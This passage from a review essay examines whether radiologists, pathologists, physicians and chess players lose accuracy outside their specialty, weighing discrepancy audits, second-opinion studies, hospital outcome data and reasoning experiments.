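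These rates are cancers found per woman screened, so they reflect sensitivity only if cancer was equally common in the women each group of radiologists screened. If it was, the general radiologists found at most 57% of the cancers, because the specialists could not have found more than 100% (1 ÷ 1.76 = 0.57). Missing at least 43% would be a very poor result, so some of the difference may come from how common cancer was in each group of women rather than from the readers.

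Jessica Leung and colleagues found a smaller difference at a San Francisco community hospital, where three specialists and six generalists read 106,405 screening mammograms. The specialists found 2.5 cancers per 1,000 and the generalists 2.0, with recall rates of 6.5% and 6.7%. The specialists' detection rate was 25% higher, but the rates are based on only about 150 and 90 cancers, so chance could explain the difference. On 52,149 diagnostic examinations, the specialists again found 25% more, at 20 cancers per 1,000 against 16. All of Leung's generalists did mammography and breast ultrasound as part of their work, which may be why they came closer to the specialists.

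Diagnostic Imaging's *What's Behind Screening Mammography Interpretation?* (2021) reports that a later analysis of the American National Mammography Database also linked performance to breast subspecialisation, but not to length of clinical experience. General radiologists read most American mammograms, according to Radiology Today, so the difference affects many women.

Lung nodules allow a more direct comparison, because the original radiologists and a chest specialist read the same scans. Doctors scan the chests of people newly diagnosed with bowel cancer to see whether it has spread, and often find small spots whose meaning is uncertain. Nordholm-Carstensen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied 841 such patients in Copenhagen in *Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules in Colorectal-Cancer*. The 71 radiologists who wrote the original reports ranged from residents to consultants, and none was dedicated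 to chest imaging. One experienced chest radiologist reread every scan without knowing their conclusions or which patients later proved to have metastases, meaning tumours that had spread to the lungs.

| | First readers | Chest radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| **73 patients with lung metastases** | | |
| Called metastasis | 39 | 58 |
| Called indeterminate | 20 | 10 |
| Called normal or benign | 14 | 5 |
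| **768 patients without** | | |
| Called metastasis | 4 | 1 |
| Called indeterminate | 62 | 37 |
| Called normal or benign | 702 | 730 |

The published sensitivities are 73.6% for the first readers and 92.1% for the chest radiologist, but they leave out every patient whose nodules the reader called indeterminate. Of all 73 patients with metastases, the first readers identified 53% and the chest radiologist 79%. If "indeterminate" also counts as a success, because it usually leads to further scans, the figures are 81% and 93%. The gap is between 12 and 26 points, depending on how much credit an indeterminate answer gets. Patients who received an indeterminate answer from the first reader waited on average 14 days longer for surgery. The chest radiologist gave fewer indeterminate answers to patients with and without metastases, and raised fewer false alarms.

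Some of the first readers were still in training, which could explain part of the gap. But two others had long experience of staging bowel and stomach cancers, and they agreed with the chest radiologist on 82.9% of their scans, hardly more than the 81.8% for the whole group. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, but long experience in a neighbouring field doesn't seem to have helped much. Two larger weaknesses are that there was only one chest radiologist, who may have been an excellent reader, and that tissue samples confirmed only a few of the metastases.

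On chest X-rays, chest radiologists and other radiologists differed in how serious their misses were. *Evaluation of competence in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Cascade, 2001) used six years of disagreements from one university department, where chest radiologists had read 184,977 X-rays and other radiologists 300,684. Reviewers anonymously graded 243 missed diagnoses by how readily they could have been made, from those nobody could have made to those a radiologist should almost always make. According to Geijer and Geijer, the total rate of incorrect diagnoses did not differ between the groups, but the non-chest radiologists had significantly more misses in each of the two most serious grades. AuntMinnie's *Standardized reporting systems would aid competency reviews in radiology, researchers say*, an account of the programme's earlier results, attributes all nine misses in the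 worst grade to the non-chest radiologists. They read 62% of the X-rays, so if both groups had been equally prone to such misses, there would have been only about a 1% chance of all nine being theirs.

This evidence is weaker than the 485,661 X-rays suggest. Only about one in 2,000 produced a graded miss. In two studies from Geijer and Geijer's review, radiologists read X-rays independently and had significant or major disagreements on 3% to 9% of them. Cascade's programme evidently recorded a small fraction of the errors, mostly those a colleague happened to dispute. Cascade also accepted that some radiologists may have had harder cases. The non-chest group included fellows and doctors assigned to the emergency department, so inexperience or time pressure might explain some of the obvious misses.

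### When the checker is outside their field

A discrepancy rate depends on the second reader's skill as well as the first reader's. In Bell and Patel's 2014 study, which Geijer and Geijer summarise, radiologists without subspecialty training in the area reported 1,303 body CT scans after hours at an American hospital, and members of its abdominal imaging division checked the reports. Primary members found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the 742 reports they checked, while secondary members, who were less specialised in abdominal imaging, found them in 2.0% of 561.

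If both sets of reports contained errors at the same rate and every discrepancy was a real error, the secondary members' detection rate was 45% of the primary members' rate. The secondary members, who were less specialised, would then have missed more than half of the serious errors even if the primary members caught them all. It is doubtful that every discrepancy was a real error, because the checkers' opinions were the only standard.

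Case mix could explain the result only if the reports checked by the primary members contained more than twice as many errors as the other group's. That is possible, since major discrepancies in the Indiana trauma audit were almost four times as common after collisions as after falls. But both groups in Bell and Patel's study checked the same kind of after-hours work, so a twofold difference would probably mean that someone had directed the difficult scans to the primary members.

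Lauritzen and colleagues reported similar results in two Norwegian studies from 2016. In one, second readers made clinically important changes to 14% of the reports on 1,071 abdominal CT scans. They made fewer when an abdominal radiologist had written the report, and more when an abdominal radiologist was checking it. In the other, which covered 1,023 chest CT scans, the rate was 9%, and chest radiologists made more important changes than other consultants did.

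Case mix is harder to rule out here, because the first reader chose which scans to have checked. A radiologist puzzled by a liver scan would sensibly ask an abdominal colleague, who would then make more changes than other checkers without being any better at checking. The result for first readers counts somewhat against this explanation. Abdominal radiologists presumably ask for help only with unusually hard abdominal scans, so second readers should change their reports more often, but they changed them less often. However, a colleague may hesitate to overrule the department's expert.

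### The same radiologists inside and outside their fellowship area

Few studies follow the same radiologists in and out of their own field. The main one, *Interpretations of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training* (Chong, Hanna and colleagues, 2022), analysed 5.9 million urgent scans that 269 radiologists at Virtual Radiologic read between 2012 and 2016. The company's radiologists read scans remotely for American hospitals. All 269 had completed a fellowship in neuroradiology, abdominal radiology or musculoskeletal radiology. A radiologist at the client hospital wrote the final report and could report any discrepancy to the company, where a committee graded it.

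On common examinations, such as CT without contrast dye, the major discrepancy rate was 0.13% in-field and 0.14% out-of-field, which was not a statistically significant difference. On advanced examinations, such as MRI, the rate was 0.26% in-field and 0.18% out-of-field. According to Health Imaging, the researchers could not explain the higher in-field rate, but they suggested that radiologists may take more time and care outside their subspecialty. It's also possible that the hardest advanced scans tended to go to the matching subspecialist.

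*Subspecialty-Specific Analysis of Discrepancy Rates of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training* (Roth, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) later analyzed the same data separately for each of the three fields. For example, it compared neuroradiologists with the other two groups on neuroradiology scans. The table gives the in-field rate of major discrepancies divided by the out-of-field rate, so a number below 1 means that subspecialists had a lower rate.

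| Type of scan | Common examinations | Advanced examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiology | 0.52 | 1.59 |
| Abdominal | no significant difference | 1.79 |
| Musculoskeletal | 1.84 | no significant difference |

The expected loss of accuracy appears only on common neuroradiology scans. It is large in relative terms, with out-of-field readers having nearly twice the rate of major discrepancies, but it was not visible in the pooled figures.

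Both analyses count only the discrepancies that client radiologists chose to report, as Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* explains. Many probably went unreported, since the overall rate of major discrepancies was 0.14%, against a pooled 2.4% in the 2014 review of CT by Wu and colleagues. Bell and Patel's result suggests that a general radiologist at a community hospital may well overlook the same subtle error that an out-of-field teleradiologist has made. The report would then count as correct, which would hide some of the accuracy lost by reading out of field. Two of the ten researchers on the 2022 study worked for the company. The results are good evidence that out-of-field reading of urgent scans produces few extra errors that hospitals notice and report, but much weaker evidence that it produces few extra errors overall.

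Research from 2025 and 2026 has added little evidence on how radiologists' accuracy changes outside their subspecialty. Crone and colleagues compared two sets of hospital reports. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026) sorted 993 urgent CT and MRI scans by subspecialty, but the first readers were still in training. Neither study tested the same qualified radiologists inside and outside their fields against a reference standard.

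### Which scans show a loss

The emergency head CT studies and Roth and colleagues' result for common neuroradiology scans can both be right, although they seem to conflict. If general radiologists missed something serious on 3 scans in 1,000 and neuroradiologists on 1.5, a study of 1,081 scans would contain only one or two extra misses. That difference would be indistinguishable from chance, even though the general radiologists' error rate was twice as high.

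The low rates for emergency head CT don't extend to every patient. *The value of double-reading pediatric trauma head CTs*, in Applied Radiology, reports that radiologists in Indiana reread 184 head CT scans of children under five with known or suspected head injuries and found many major errors in the first reports, especially missed bleeding and fractures. But not every child's image is hard for a non-specialist to read. Geijer and Geijer list a study of 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs that found an error rate of 2.7%, after a paediatric radiologist reread each one without seeing the official report and a second radiologist settled the differences.

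Body scans generally produce more disagreement than head scans. Crone and colleagues quote pooled major discrepancy rates of 2.8% for chest CT and 2.7% for abdominal CT, compared with 0.8% for the head and 0.7% for the spine. Subspecialty does not explain all of this difference. When colleagues in one American department reviewed each other's work as a group, the musculoskeletal and abdominal divisions also had the highest discordance rates.

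Less specialised readers did worse on mammograms and on lung nodules in cancer patients, and less specialised checkers probably did worse on body CT. Any loss of accuracy on emergency head CT is small in absolute terms. No loss has appeared on common urgent abdominal or musculoskeletal scans, but that evidence depends on voluntary reports. A plausible explanation is that radiologists reading mammograms and lung nodules must find something faint or judge what it means, while on urgent scans they mainly need to see whether anything dangerous is present. Cascade's chest X-rays don't fit this explanation well, because the additional abnormalities that non-chest radiologists missed there were the obvious ones.

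## Pathology second opinions and specialists treating patients outside their specialty

In the radiology audits, researchers often settled a dispute by looking up the pathologist's diagnosis of the tissue. But pathologists disagree too. When a patient moves to a specialist centre, a pathologist who specialises in one organ may reread slides that a general pathologist has already reported.

In a second opinion, both pathologists look at the same slides, so a change in the disease between readings can't explain a disagreement. Establishing who was right is harder because pathologists seldom have a more reliable test. Researchers therefore often use the subspecialist's diagnosis as the reference standard, which makes the subspecialist 100% accurate by definition. Lysack and colleagues argue that expert second opinions measure precision, which can stand in for accuracy where no gold standard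 exists, but this works only if the experts are usually right.

Some disputes between pathologists can be checked independently by repeating the laboratory staining. *Breast pathology second review identifies clinically significant discrepancies* reports clinically significant discrepancies in more than 10% of patients. A quarter of these discrepancies concerned biomarkers, proteins in the tumour that help doctors choose drugs. Most of the biomarker disputes were about interpretation, but in 20% of discrepant cases repeat staining supported the new finding.

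### How often subspecialists change the diagnosis

In September 2011, subspecialist pathologists at a large cancer centre reread slides from other institutions for 2,718 patients. According to *Second opinion pathologic review is a patient safety mechanism*, they disagreed with the original report in 25% of cases. Most of the changes were minor, but in 169 cases (6.2%) the change could have affected the patient's care. *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review* covered 4,239 cases from 2018. About 4.7% had a major disagreement, and only about a fifth of those (1% of all cases) changed the patient's management.

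Pathologists disagree far more about some organs than others. In an older audit, *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital*, the second pathologist changed 9.5% of diagnoses in the membranes that line the chest and abdomen, 5.1% in the female reproductive tract, 0.6% in the lung and none in the endocrine glands. Disagreement can be higher for urological cancers. *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* cites one study in which subspecialists disagreed with 26% to 33% of bladder tumour reports, and another in which they disagreed with 44% of Gleason scores, which grade how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. The new Gleason scores would have changed treatment for only 10% of the patients.

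The lowest recent discrepancy rates come from a hospital department's audit of its own record. Patel, Bernacki and Zhang (2025), in *Ensuring Diagnostic Integrity*, report a discrepancy rate of 2.2% over 40 years of consultations with other institutions, with 0.9% major and 0.03% affecting care.

As with scans, these rates give only an upper limit on the gap in accuracy. At the cancer centre, that limit is 6.2 percentage points for diagnoses that mattered for care.

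### Testing the experts against later cancers

Barrett's oesophagus allows a better test. In this condition, acid reflux has changed the lining of the gullet, which raises the risk of cancer. Pathologists look for dysplasia, meaning abnormal cells that may turn cancerous, and grade it low or high. They often disagree about low-grade dysplasia because it looks much like ordinary inflammation. Doctors keep examining these patients for years, so researchers can find out who later developed high-grade dysplasia or cancer.

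*Performance of gastrointestinal pathologists within a national digital review panel* summarises two Dutch studies in which experts reread community diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia. The experts downgraded 73% to 85% of the cases to no dysplasia. About 10% of the patients whose diagnosis they confirmed progressed to more serious disease each year, while the downgraded patients had a low risk. These outcomes show, independently of anyone's opinion of the experts, that they separated high-risk from low-risk patients who had all received the same original diagnosis.

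The Dutch studies began with patients whom general pathologists had diagnosed with dysplasia, so they can't show how much dysplasia general pathologists missed. The risk was even higher when several experts agreed on the diagnosis, so some of the benefit may come from having more readers rather than more specialised ones.

A London study found a much smaller difference in progression between confirmed and downgraded patients. Hussein, Sehgal and colleagues (2021), in *The natural history of low-grade dysplasia in Barrett's esophagus and risk factors*, had at least two expert pathologists review the biopsies of patients referred to a specialist centre. The experts confirmed low-grade dysplasia in 42 of 133 outside referrals (32%), close to the Dutch rate. After five years, 59% of the confirmed patients and 74% of the downgraded patients had not progressed. This corresponds to a risk of about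 10% a year for the confirmed patients (0.9⁵ = 0.59) and nearly 6% for the downgraded patients, whose risk was therefore not low.

The experts may have been wrong about some of the downgraded patients. Or they may have read the slides correctly, but the biopsy had missed a patch of dysplasia elsewhere in the gullet. Treatment might also have narrowed the difference, if doctors treated more of the confirmed patients and so prevented some cancers.

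A study of how expertise affects accuracy should have generalists and subspecialists read the same slides, then compare their diagnoses with the patients' later disease. *The Tissue Systems Pathology Test Outperforms Pathology Review in Risk Stratifying Patients* (2023) used this design. Thirty pathologists independently read biopsies from 154 patients with a community diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia, 24 of whom progressed within five years. According to Castle Biosciences, which sells the laboratory test that the study compared with the pathologists, the panel had 16 community generalists and 14 gastrointestinal experts. On average, the pathologists identified 63% of the patients who progressed, but individual pathologists identified as few as 8 of the 24 (33%) and as many as 21 (88%).

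That range covers generalists and experts together, so subspecialty might explain much of it or very little. High sensitivity is also easy to achieve on these slides, because a pathologist who left every original diagnosis of dysplasia unchanged would have identified all 24 patients, with 130 false alarms.

The review *Barrett's Esophagus* describes a study in which three experienced gastrointestinal pathologists downgraded nearly 40% of the high-grade dysplasia diagnoses made by general pathologists. In another study it describes, even gastrointestinal pathologists who saw many Barrett's cases agreed poorly with each other.

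Even an expert consensus diagnosis predicts cancer only roughly. In *Value of cyclin A immunohistochemistry for cancer risk stratification*, local and expert pathologists disagreed on 29% of biopsy series, and further experts settled the disputes. The resulting consensus diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia had a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 78% for later progression. Because a patient with real dysplasia may never develop cancer, later disease can validate a pathologist's diagnoses across a group of patients but can't prove any single diagnosis right or wrong. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* recommends that courts consider this loose link between diagnosis and outcome when judging an alleged error.

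### Referral diagnoses at the Mayo Clinic

Some second opinions cover the whole patient instead of a slide or a scan. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr, Beckman and colleagues, 2017) compared the referral diagnosis with the final diagnosis for 286 primary care patients sent to an academic medical centre. The two matched in 36 cases (12%). The final diagnosis refined the original in 188 (66%) and was distinctly different in 62 (21%).

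The Mayo Clinic, where the study took place, combined the last two groups in its press release and announced that as many as 88% of patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. But refining a diagnosis doesn't always mean correcting an error. If a family doctor writes "abdominal pain, cause unclear" and the hospital finds gallstones, the first diagnosis was incomplete, and the doctor was right to refer the patient.

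Accounts of the study also differ on who made the final diagnosis. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of Van Such and colleagues refers to subspecialists, but the Mayo Clinic says the patients went to its General Internal Medicine Division. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants referred half of the patients, and physicians referred the other half. The results did not differ significantly between the two groups.

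The study compared a first impression in primary care with the result of a fuller investigation at a major hospital, done partly or mostly by generalists. It had no independent check on the final diagnosis, and its patients were those whose doctors had already decided they needed help. The 21% therefore doesn't measure how much less accurate experts are outside their subspecialty.

### Hospital patients of out-of-field subspecialists

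Hospital records offer another way to compare doctors inside and outside their field, because deaths and lengths of stay don't require a second expert's judgment. The best-known study of this kind came largely from the Cedars-Sinai health system in Los Angeles, although its patients were in Ohio. *SUBSPECIALISTS*, a conference abstract by Weingarten, Lloyd and Braunstein (2000), gave the first results, and *Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care* (2002) followed as the full paper.

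The researchers analysed 5,112 admissions under 301 physicians at six hospitals in the Cleveland area. The patients had pneumonia, a heart attack, heart failure or bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Subspecialists working outside their field, such as a lung specialist treating heart failure, cared for 25% of these patients. The researchers used a scoring system called CHOICE to adjust length of stay and death rates for how sick the patients were.

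The table shows how much longer patients stayed under out-of-field subspecialists, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Compared with in-field subspecialists | Compared with general internists |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23% (15 to 32) | 16% (8 to 26) |
| Upper digestive bleeding | 22% (7 to 39) | 15% (2 to 30) |
| Pneumonia | 14% (5 to 24) | 18% (9 to 28) |

Patients of out-of-field subspecialists also had 1.46 times the odds of dying in hospital, compared with patients of in-field subspecialists. If 8% of the in-field doctors' patients died, for instance, about 11% of the out-of-field doctors' patients would die. The result only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.047), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.1.

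The longer stays are unlikely to be due to one group being better doctors overall. Cardiologists were in-field for heart failure and out-of-field for pneumonia, and the reverse was true of lung specialists. If cardiologists were just better doctors, their patients should have had shorter stays for both conditions. Instead, for each condition, patients stayed longer under the out-of-field doctors.

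### Whether generalists do better

Scott and Campbell (2018) argue in *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses* that a specialist outside their field is a worse choice than a generalist, especially for patients with several conditions. Such patients often have vague symptoms that could come from more than one organ system. A specialist tends to favour explanations from their own specialty, a bias that *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003) tested experimentally. A specialist who finds nothing then refers the patient, on a best guess, to another specialist who may have the same bias. The patient accumulates tests, false alarms and prescriptions along the way. Scott and Campbell think a generalist would consider a wider range of diagnoses from the start and order fewer tests.

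The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for its consequences is thin. Scott and Campbell write that out-of-field specialists are less efficient diagnosticians than generalists and provide lower-quality care, even after adjustment for severity. They cite only the Cleveland study for this, and it didn't measure diagnosis. The longer stays it found do support the claim of inefficiency. But the higher mortality was relative to in-field subspecialists, and the published summary reports no excess deaths relative to general internists.

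The study also did not test the claim about patients with several conditions. It selected patients by one main diagnosis, and its headline results don't separate patients with other diseases from those without. A direct test would measure whether the gap between generalists and out-of-field specialists is wider for patients with many diseases than for patients with one.

Scott and Campbell also cite a 2004 study by Parekh and colleagues, which found that general internists tended to provide more economical care. In Today's Hospitalist's *A look at how specialty can affect physician performance*, Parekh said that the study included relatively few subspecialists and that experience with general medical patients was key to efficiency. If he is right, a cardiologist who regularly treats general patients might be as efficient as a generalist.

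Later research on generalists has had similar results. *Relevant vs non-relevant subspecialist for patients hospitalised in internal medicine* (Berg, Hurtig and Steinsbekk, 2022) summarises a 2018 Canadian study by Bai and colleagues in which general internists' patients had shorter stays than specialists' patients, but the same rates of death and readmission. Generalists may well be quicker without being more accurate, and length of stay isn't a dependable sign of quality. The paper also describes a 2021 study by Smyth and colleagues in which patients stayed longer after a hospital began assigning them to the relevant subspecialist, with no significant effect on deaths.

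### A Norwegian hospital with two consultants

Berg and colleagues studied a small hospital in rural Norway where only two internal medicine consultants worked each week. In a large hospital, a doctor working out of field can easily ask the right colleague for advice, which may hide any weakness, but in this hospital that colleague was often absent. They used staff rosters for 11,059 emergency admissions to check whether a consultant with a relevant subspecialty had been present during the first three days, and found that one had been in 73% of cases.

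Patients with a relevant subspecialist had 0.91 times the odds of an emergency readmission and 0.71 times the odds of dying in hospital, and they stayed 0.18 days longer. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Berg and colleagues concluded that the hospital had no reason to change its staffing.

The mortality result is nevertheless similar to Cleveland's. With the comparison reversed to match Cleveland's, the odds of death were 1.41 times as high without a relevant subspecialist (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.08), compared with 1.46 times in Cleveland (about 1.0 to 2.1). The two estimates are practically the same, although Cleveland's was just statistically significant and this one narrowly missed. A rough pooling of the two gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 (1.1 to 1.9), which is more precise but still contains any bias the studies share.

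Errors in Berg and colleagues' classification probably shrank the difference. If either consultant on the roster had the relevant subspecialty, the researchers assumed that doctor was in charge. A check of 25 such admissions found four whose records did not mention a relevant subspecialist.

### How patients reach their doctors

Patients aren't assigned to doctors at random. At the Norwegian hospital, they usually went to the consultant most competent in their main complaint. A patient with obvious heart failure is easy to send to a cardiologist, but one with a confusing illness may end up with a doctor in any specialty, and confusing illnesses may be more dangerous. Sorting can also make subspecialists' results look worse if other doctors send them the sickest patients.

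Adjustment removes only the differences between patients that hospitals record. The Cleveland researchers had a severity score. Berg and colleagues adjusted for age and other diseases but had no measure of the current illness's severity. Doyle (2020), in *Physician Characteristics and Patient Survival*, tries to avoid this problem by using the mix of doctors available when a patient arrived through the emergency department, which should have little to do with how sick the patient was. Nobody seems to have used this method to compare subspecialists working inside and outside their field.

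Misdiagnosis can also distort the comparison. In the Norwegian data, the discharging doctor chose the primary diagnosis, and the researchers used it to decide whose field the patient belonged to. If a lung specialist mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and discharges the patient with that diagnosis, the records show a lung specialist treating a lung disease. One of the out-of-field errors most important to count then appears as an in-field case.

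Deaths are also an insensitive measure of diagnostic accuracy, because most wrong diagnoses aren't fatal. If out-of-field doctors misdiagnosed 10 more patients in every 100, and one in 20 of those extra errors were fatal, hospital mortality would rise by half a percentage point, from the Norwegian hospital's 3.2% to 3.7%. A study would need about 21,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but Berg and colleagues had mortality data for only 8,657 patients in total.

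## Experiments with physicians and chess players inside and outside their specialty

In hospital records, someone has always chosen which doctor sees each patient. An experimenter can instead give every participant the same written case or chess position, with an answer known in advance. The main chess experiment also tests each participant inside and outside their own specialty, which holds general ability constant. Most of the medical experiments only compare specialists in the relevant field with specialists in another.

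### Chess players in unfamiliar openings

Strong chess players memorise long sequences of moves for the opening, the first phase of the game. There are far too many to learn them all, so players specialise. Someone who always plays the French Defence, for example, will know the resulting positions much better than those of the Sicilian Defence.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested expert chess players of about equal overall strength who specialised in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems from openings inside and outside their specialty. Positions unfamiliar to one player could be familiar to another, so the results are unlikely to be due to some positions being harder.

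The players did better on both tasks when the positions came from their own openings. On those positions, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

Chess ratings show how large that gap is. Chess organisations calculate Elo ratings from players' results, and Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, describe the scale as having a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points. One standard deviation is therefore 200 points. The usual formula for a player rated *D* points above an opponent is:

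expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a player rated 200 points above her opponent (*D* = 200) has an expected score of 0.76, compared with 0.50 between equals. Chassy and Gobet conclude that a grandmaster outside her specialty would play only at the level of a master.

That would be a serious loss for a professional, but a master rated 2300 who played like a 2100 would still expect to score 97% against an average player. The conversion is approximate because Bilalić and colleagues tested single positions. The loss may be smaller over a full game, since players eventually move beyond the opening.

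The same loss of skill can reduce accuracy by very different amounts, depending on how hard the problems are. Suppose each problem has a rating, as if it were an opponent, and solving it counts as a win. The table shows how accuracy changes when a player's rating drops by 200 points.

| Player's in-field advantage over the problem | Solved in-field | Solved out-of-field | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
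| 800 points (very easy) | 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 400 points | 91% | 76% | 15 |
| 200 points | 76% | 50% | 26 |
| None (hard) | 50% | 24% | 26 |

On the easiest problems, accuracy hardly changes even though the error rate triples. A study would need more than 700 problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the small fall in accuracy, compared with about 50 for the fall from 76% to 50%. Nobody has rated radiologists on such a scale, but the pattern resembles the small absolute losses on emergency head CT and the larger ones on uncertain lung nodules.

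Bilalić and colleagues also found that players considered more alternatives in unfamiliar positions than in their own openings, but followed each one less far. Considering more alternatives limits how far ahead a player can look in the same amount of time, because the number of positions to examine multiplies with every move. A player with time to examine 81 final positions can look four moves ahead if they consider three options at each move (3⁴ = 81), but only two moves ahead if they consider nine (9² = 81).

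### Heart specialists diagnosing a thyroid patient

Joseph and Patel looked for a similar difference among doctors in *Domain Knowledge and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning* (1990). They gave a case of a hormone disorder to four endocrinologists, who specialise in such disorders, and five cardiologists. All nine had practised in their fields for five to ten years. An earlier conference paper, *Problem Representation and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning* (1987), describes the experiment in detail.

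The patient was a drowsy, breathless woman of 63 who had long been tired and constipated and had gained 30 pounds. Another doctor had diagnosed chronic laryngitis and prescribed potassium iodide, which is harmless to healthy people but set off a crisis in her because her thyroid gland was underactive. The full diagnosis had three parts: an underactive thyroid, an impending myxoedema coma (which severe thyroid failure can cause), and the underlying autoimmune disease, Hashimoto's thyroiditis. The doctors read the case on a computer in 25 short segments and thought aloud after each.

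According to Joseph and Patel, the endocrinologists and cardiologists were equally good at picking out the important findings, and both groups arrived at accurate hypotheses. The endocrinologists did so one segment sooner for the underactive thyroid, two sooner for myxoedema and four sooner for Hashimoto's. After the seventh segment, they proposed few new diagnoses and used later findings to confirm the ones they had. The cardiologists kept adding possible diagnoses and couldn't eliminate the wrong ones.

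The seventh segment mentioned vitiligo, patches of skin that have lost their colour, which often accompanies autoimmune disease. One endocrinologist thought at once of Hashimoto's. A cardiologist, working outside their specialty, also recognised an autoimmune process but chose the wrong disease, pernicious anaemia. Joseph and Patel inferred that specialist knowledge matters more for judging hypotheses than for thinking of them.

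Their transcripts don't support this very firmly. In *Diagnostic Reasoning of High- and Low-Domain Knowledge Clinicians*, Elstein, Kleinmuntz and colleagues reanalysed eight of the nine transcripts with their own coding schemes and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the endocrinologists and the cardiologists. All eight doctors identified the underactive thyroid and the myxoedema, and two of the four in each specialty identified Hashimoto's. Both groups considered similar numbers of new diagnoses.

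The timing also looked different. Two endocrinologists had thought of myxoedema by the fourth segment, but the other two took until the eighth and the seventeenth. All four cardiologists thought of it at the fifth or sixth. On these figures, the cardiologists were faster on average, whereas Joseph and Patel found the opposite from nearly the same transcripts.

The reanalysis confirmed that the endocrinologists linked findings to diagnoses more often. Elstein and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists could recognise an abnormality without knowing well enough which diseases it pointed to. The equal scores on Hashimoto's do not show that accuracy stays the same outside a doctor's field, because with four doctors in each group, two successes against two are compatible with a true difference of about 50 percentage points in either direction. The other weakness is that everyone diagnosed the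 same patient, which recruiting more cardiologists would not have fixed.

### Encapsulated knowledge

Medical students learn disease as long chains of cause and effect. For example, bacteria on a dirty needle enter the blood, the immune system reacts, blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls and the patient develops a fever. With practice, doctors learn to group most of these steps under one concept, sepsis, and recall the details when necessary. Psychologists call this encapsulated knowledge.

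Rikers, Loyens and Schmidt (2004) found that generalists also have encapsulated knowledge. Family doctors judged whether medical items were related faster and more accurately than second-year and fourth-year students, and they performed best on encapsulated concepts.

In *On the constraints of encapsulated knowledge*, Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2002) tested whether specialists lose this advantage outside their field. They predicted that out-of-field doctors would have to reason through the underlying biology instead. Cardiologists and neurologists studied two cases for three minutes each. After each case, they gave a diagnosis, wrote down everything they remembered and explained the patient's signs and symptoms. The cardiologists, who were the experts on these cases, diagnosed them more accurately and used more encapsulated concepts in their recall and explanations.

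The result fits the prediction, but without the same neurologists' results on neurological cases, we can't tell whether leaving their field changed how they reasoned.

*Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (2000), published two years earlier by the same researchers, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that more advanced participants used a larger share of encapsulated concepts even on cases outside the experts' field, as earlier studies had found for cases within it. The researchers concluded that doctors process both kinds of case in essentially the same way.

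The two results are compatible, because the 2000 study compared levels of training and the 2002 study compared specialties. A neurologist may use fewer encapsulated concepts than a cardiologist on a heart case and still use far more than a student. If so, specialists working outside their field lose only part of their advantage over beginners.

### From recognising a pattern to working it out

The chess and medical research suggests a common explanation for why experts get worse outside their area. Through practice, experts store many patterns in memory, which chess researchers call chunks. Chassy and Gobet cite estimates of 10,000 to 300,000 chunks for grandmasters. Patterns that a player uses often may grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A doctor's template for an underactive thyroid might have slots for the cause, the severity and whatever made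 it suddenly worse.

When new findings match a stored pattern, the expert recognises it quickly. Patel, Arocha and Groen (1987), in *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization In Diagnostic Explanation*, call this forward reasoning, because it runs from the findings to the diagnosis. The expert also knows from the pattern what else to expect. If the thyroid is failing, for example, certain test results should follow, and a result that doesn't fit counts against the diagnosis. The expert can therefore test a few hypotheses thoroughly and ignore most of the others.

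A doctor who doesn't recognize the pattern has to interpret each finding more or less separately. Tiredness suggests one list of diseases, weight gain another and breathlessness a third. The doctor picks a candidate and uses general knowledge of how the body works to check whether it explains the findings. This is slower and leaves more possibilities open. One doctor can therefore quickly recognize a condition that another has to work out. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, a review of the research, likewise says that a case's difficulty depends on the clinician's knowledge and experience.

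The evidence from chess supports this explanation better than the evidence from medicine. Bilalić and colleagues found that players of similar strength switched from deep to broad search when they faced positions outside the openings they specialized in. Elstein and colleagues confirmed that physicians made weaker links between findings and diagnoses outside their specialty, but did not confirm that they considered more hypotheses.

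If the explanation is right, out-of-field experts should lose less accuracy when they have plenty of time. General reasoning can reach the right answer, but it takes longer, so a three-minute limit should lower a neurologist's accuracy on a heart case more than a cardiologist's. Chong and colleagues suspected that their teleradiologists took extra time and care outside their fellowship areas, which might also explain why they had no more reported errors there.

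### The pull toward one's own specialty

Experts working outside their field bring a large stock of patterns from their own, and some of those will partly fit a new problem. *Medical errors as a result of specialization* tested whether this leads doctors to see their own specialty's diseases in other specialties' patients. Thirty-two certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine each worked through four cases. The researchers recorded their spoken reasoning and the probabilities they gave to each diagnosis.

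The doctors seemed to favor diagnoses from their own specialty. They proposed more diagnoses from within it than from outside it, and gave the ones from within it higher probabilities. This is consistent with the claim that specialists need fewer hypotheses for cases in their own field, because a cardiologist faced with a thyroid problem may propose too many diagnoses in total, with too many of them cardiac.

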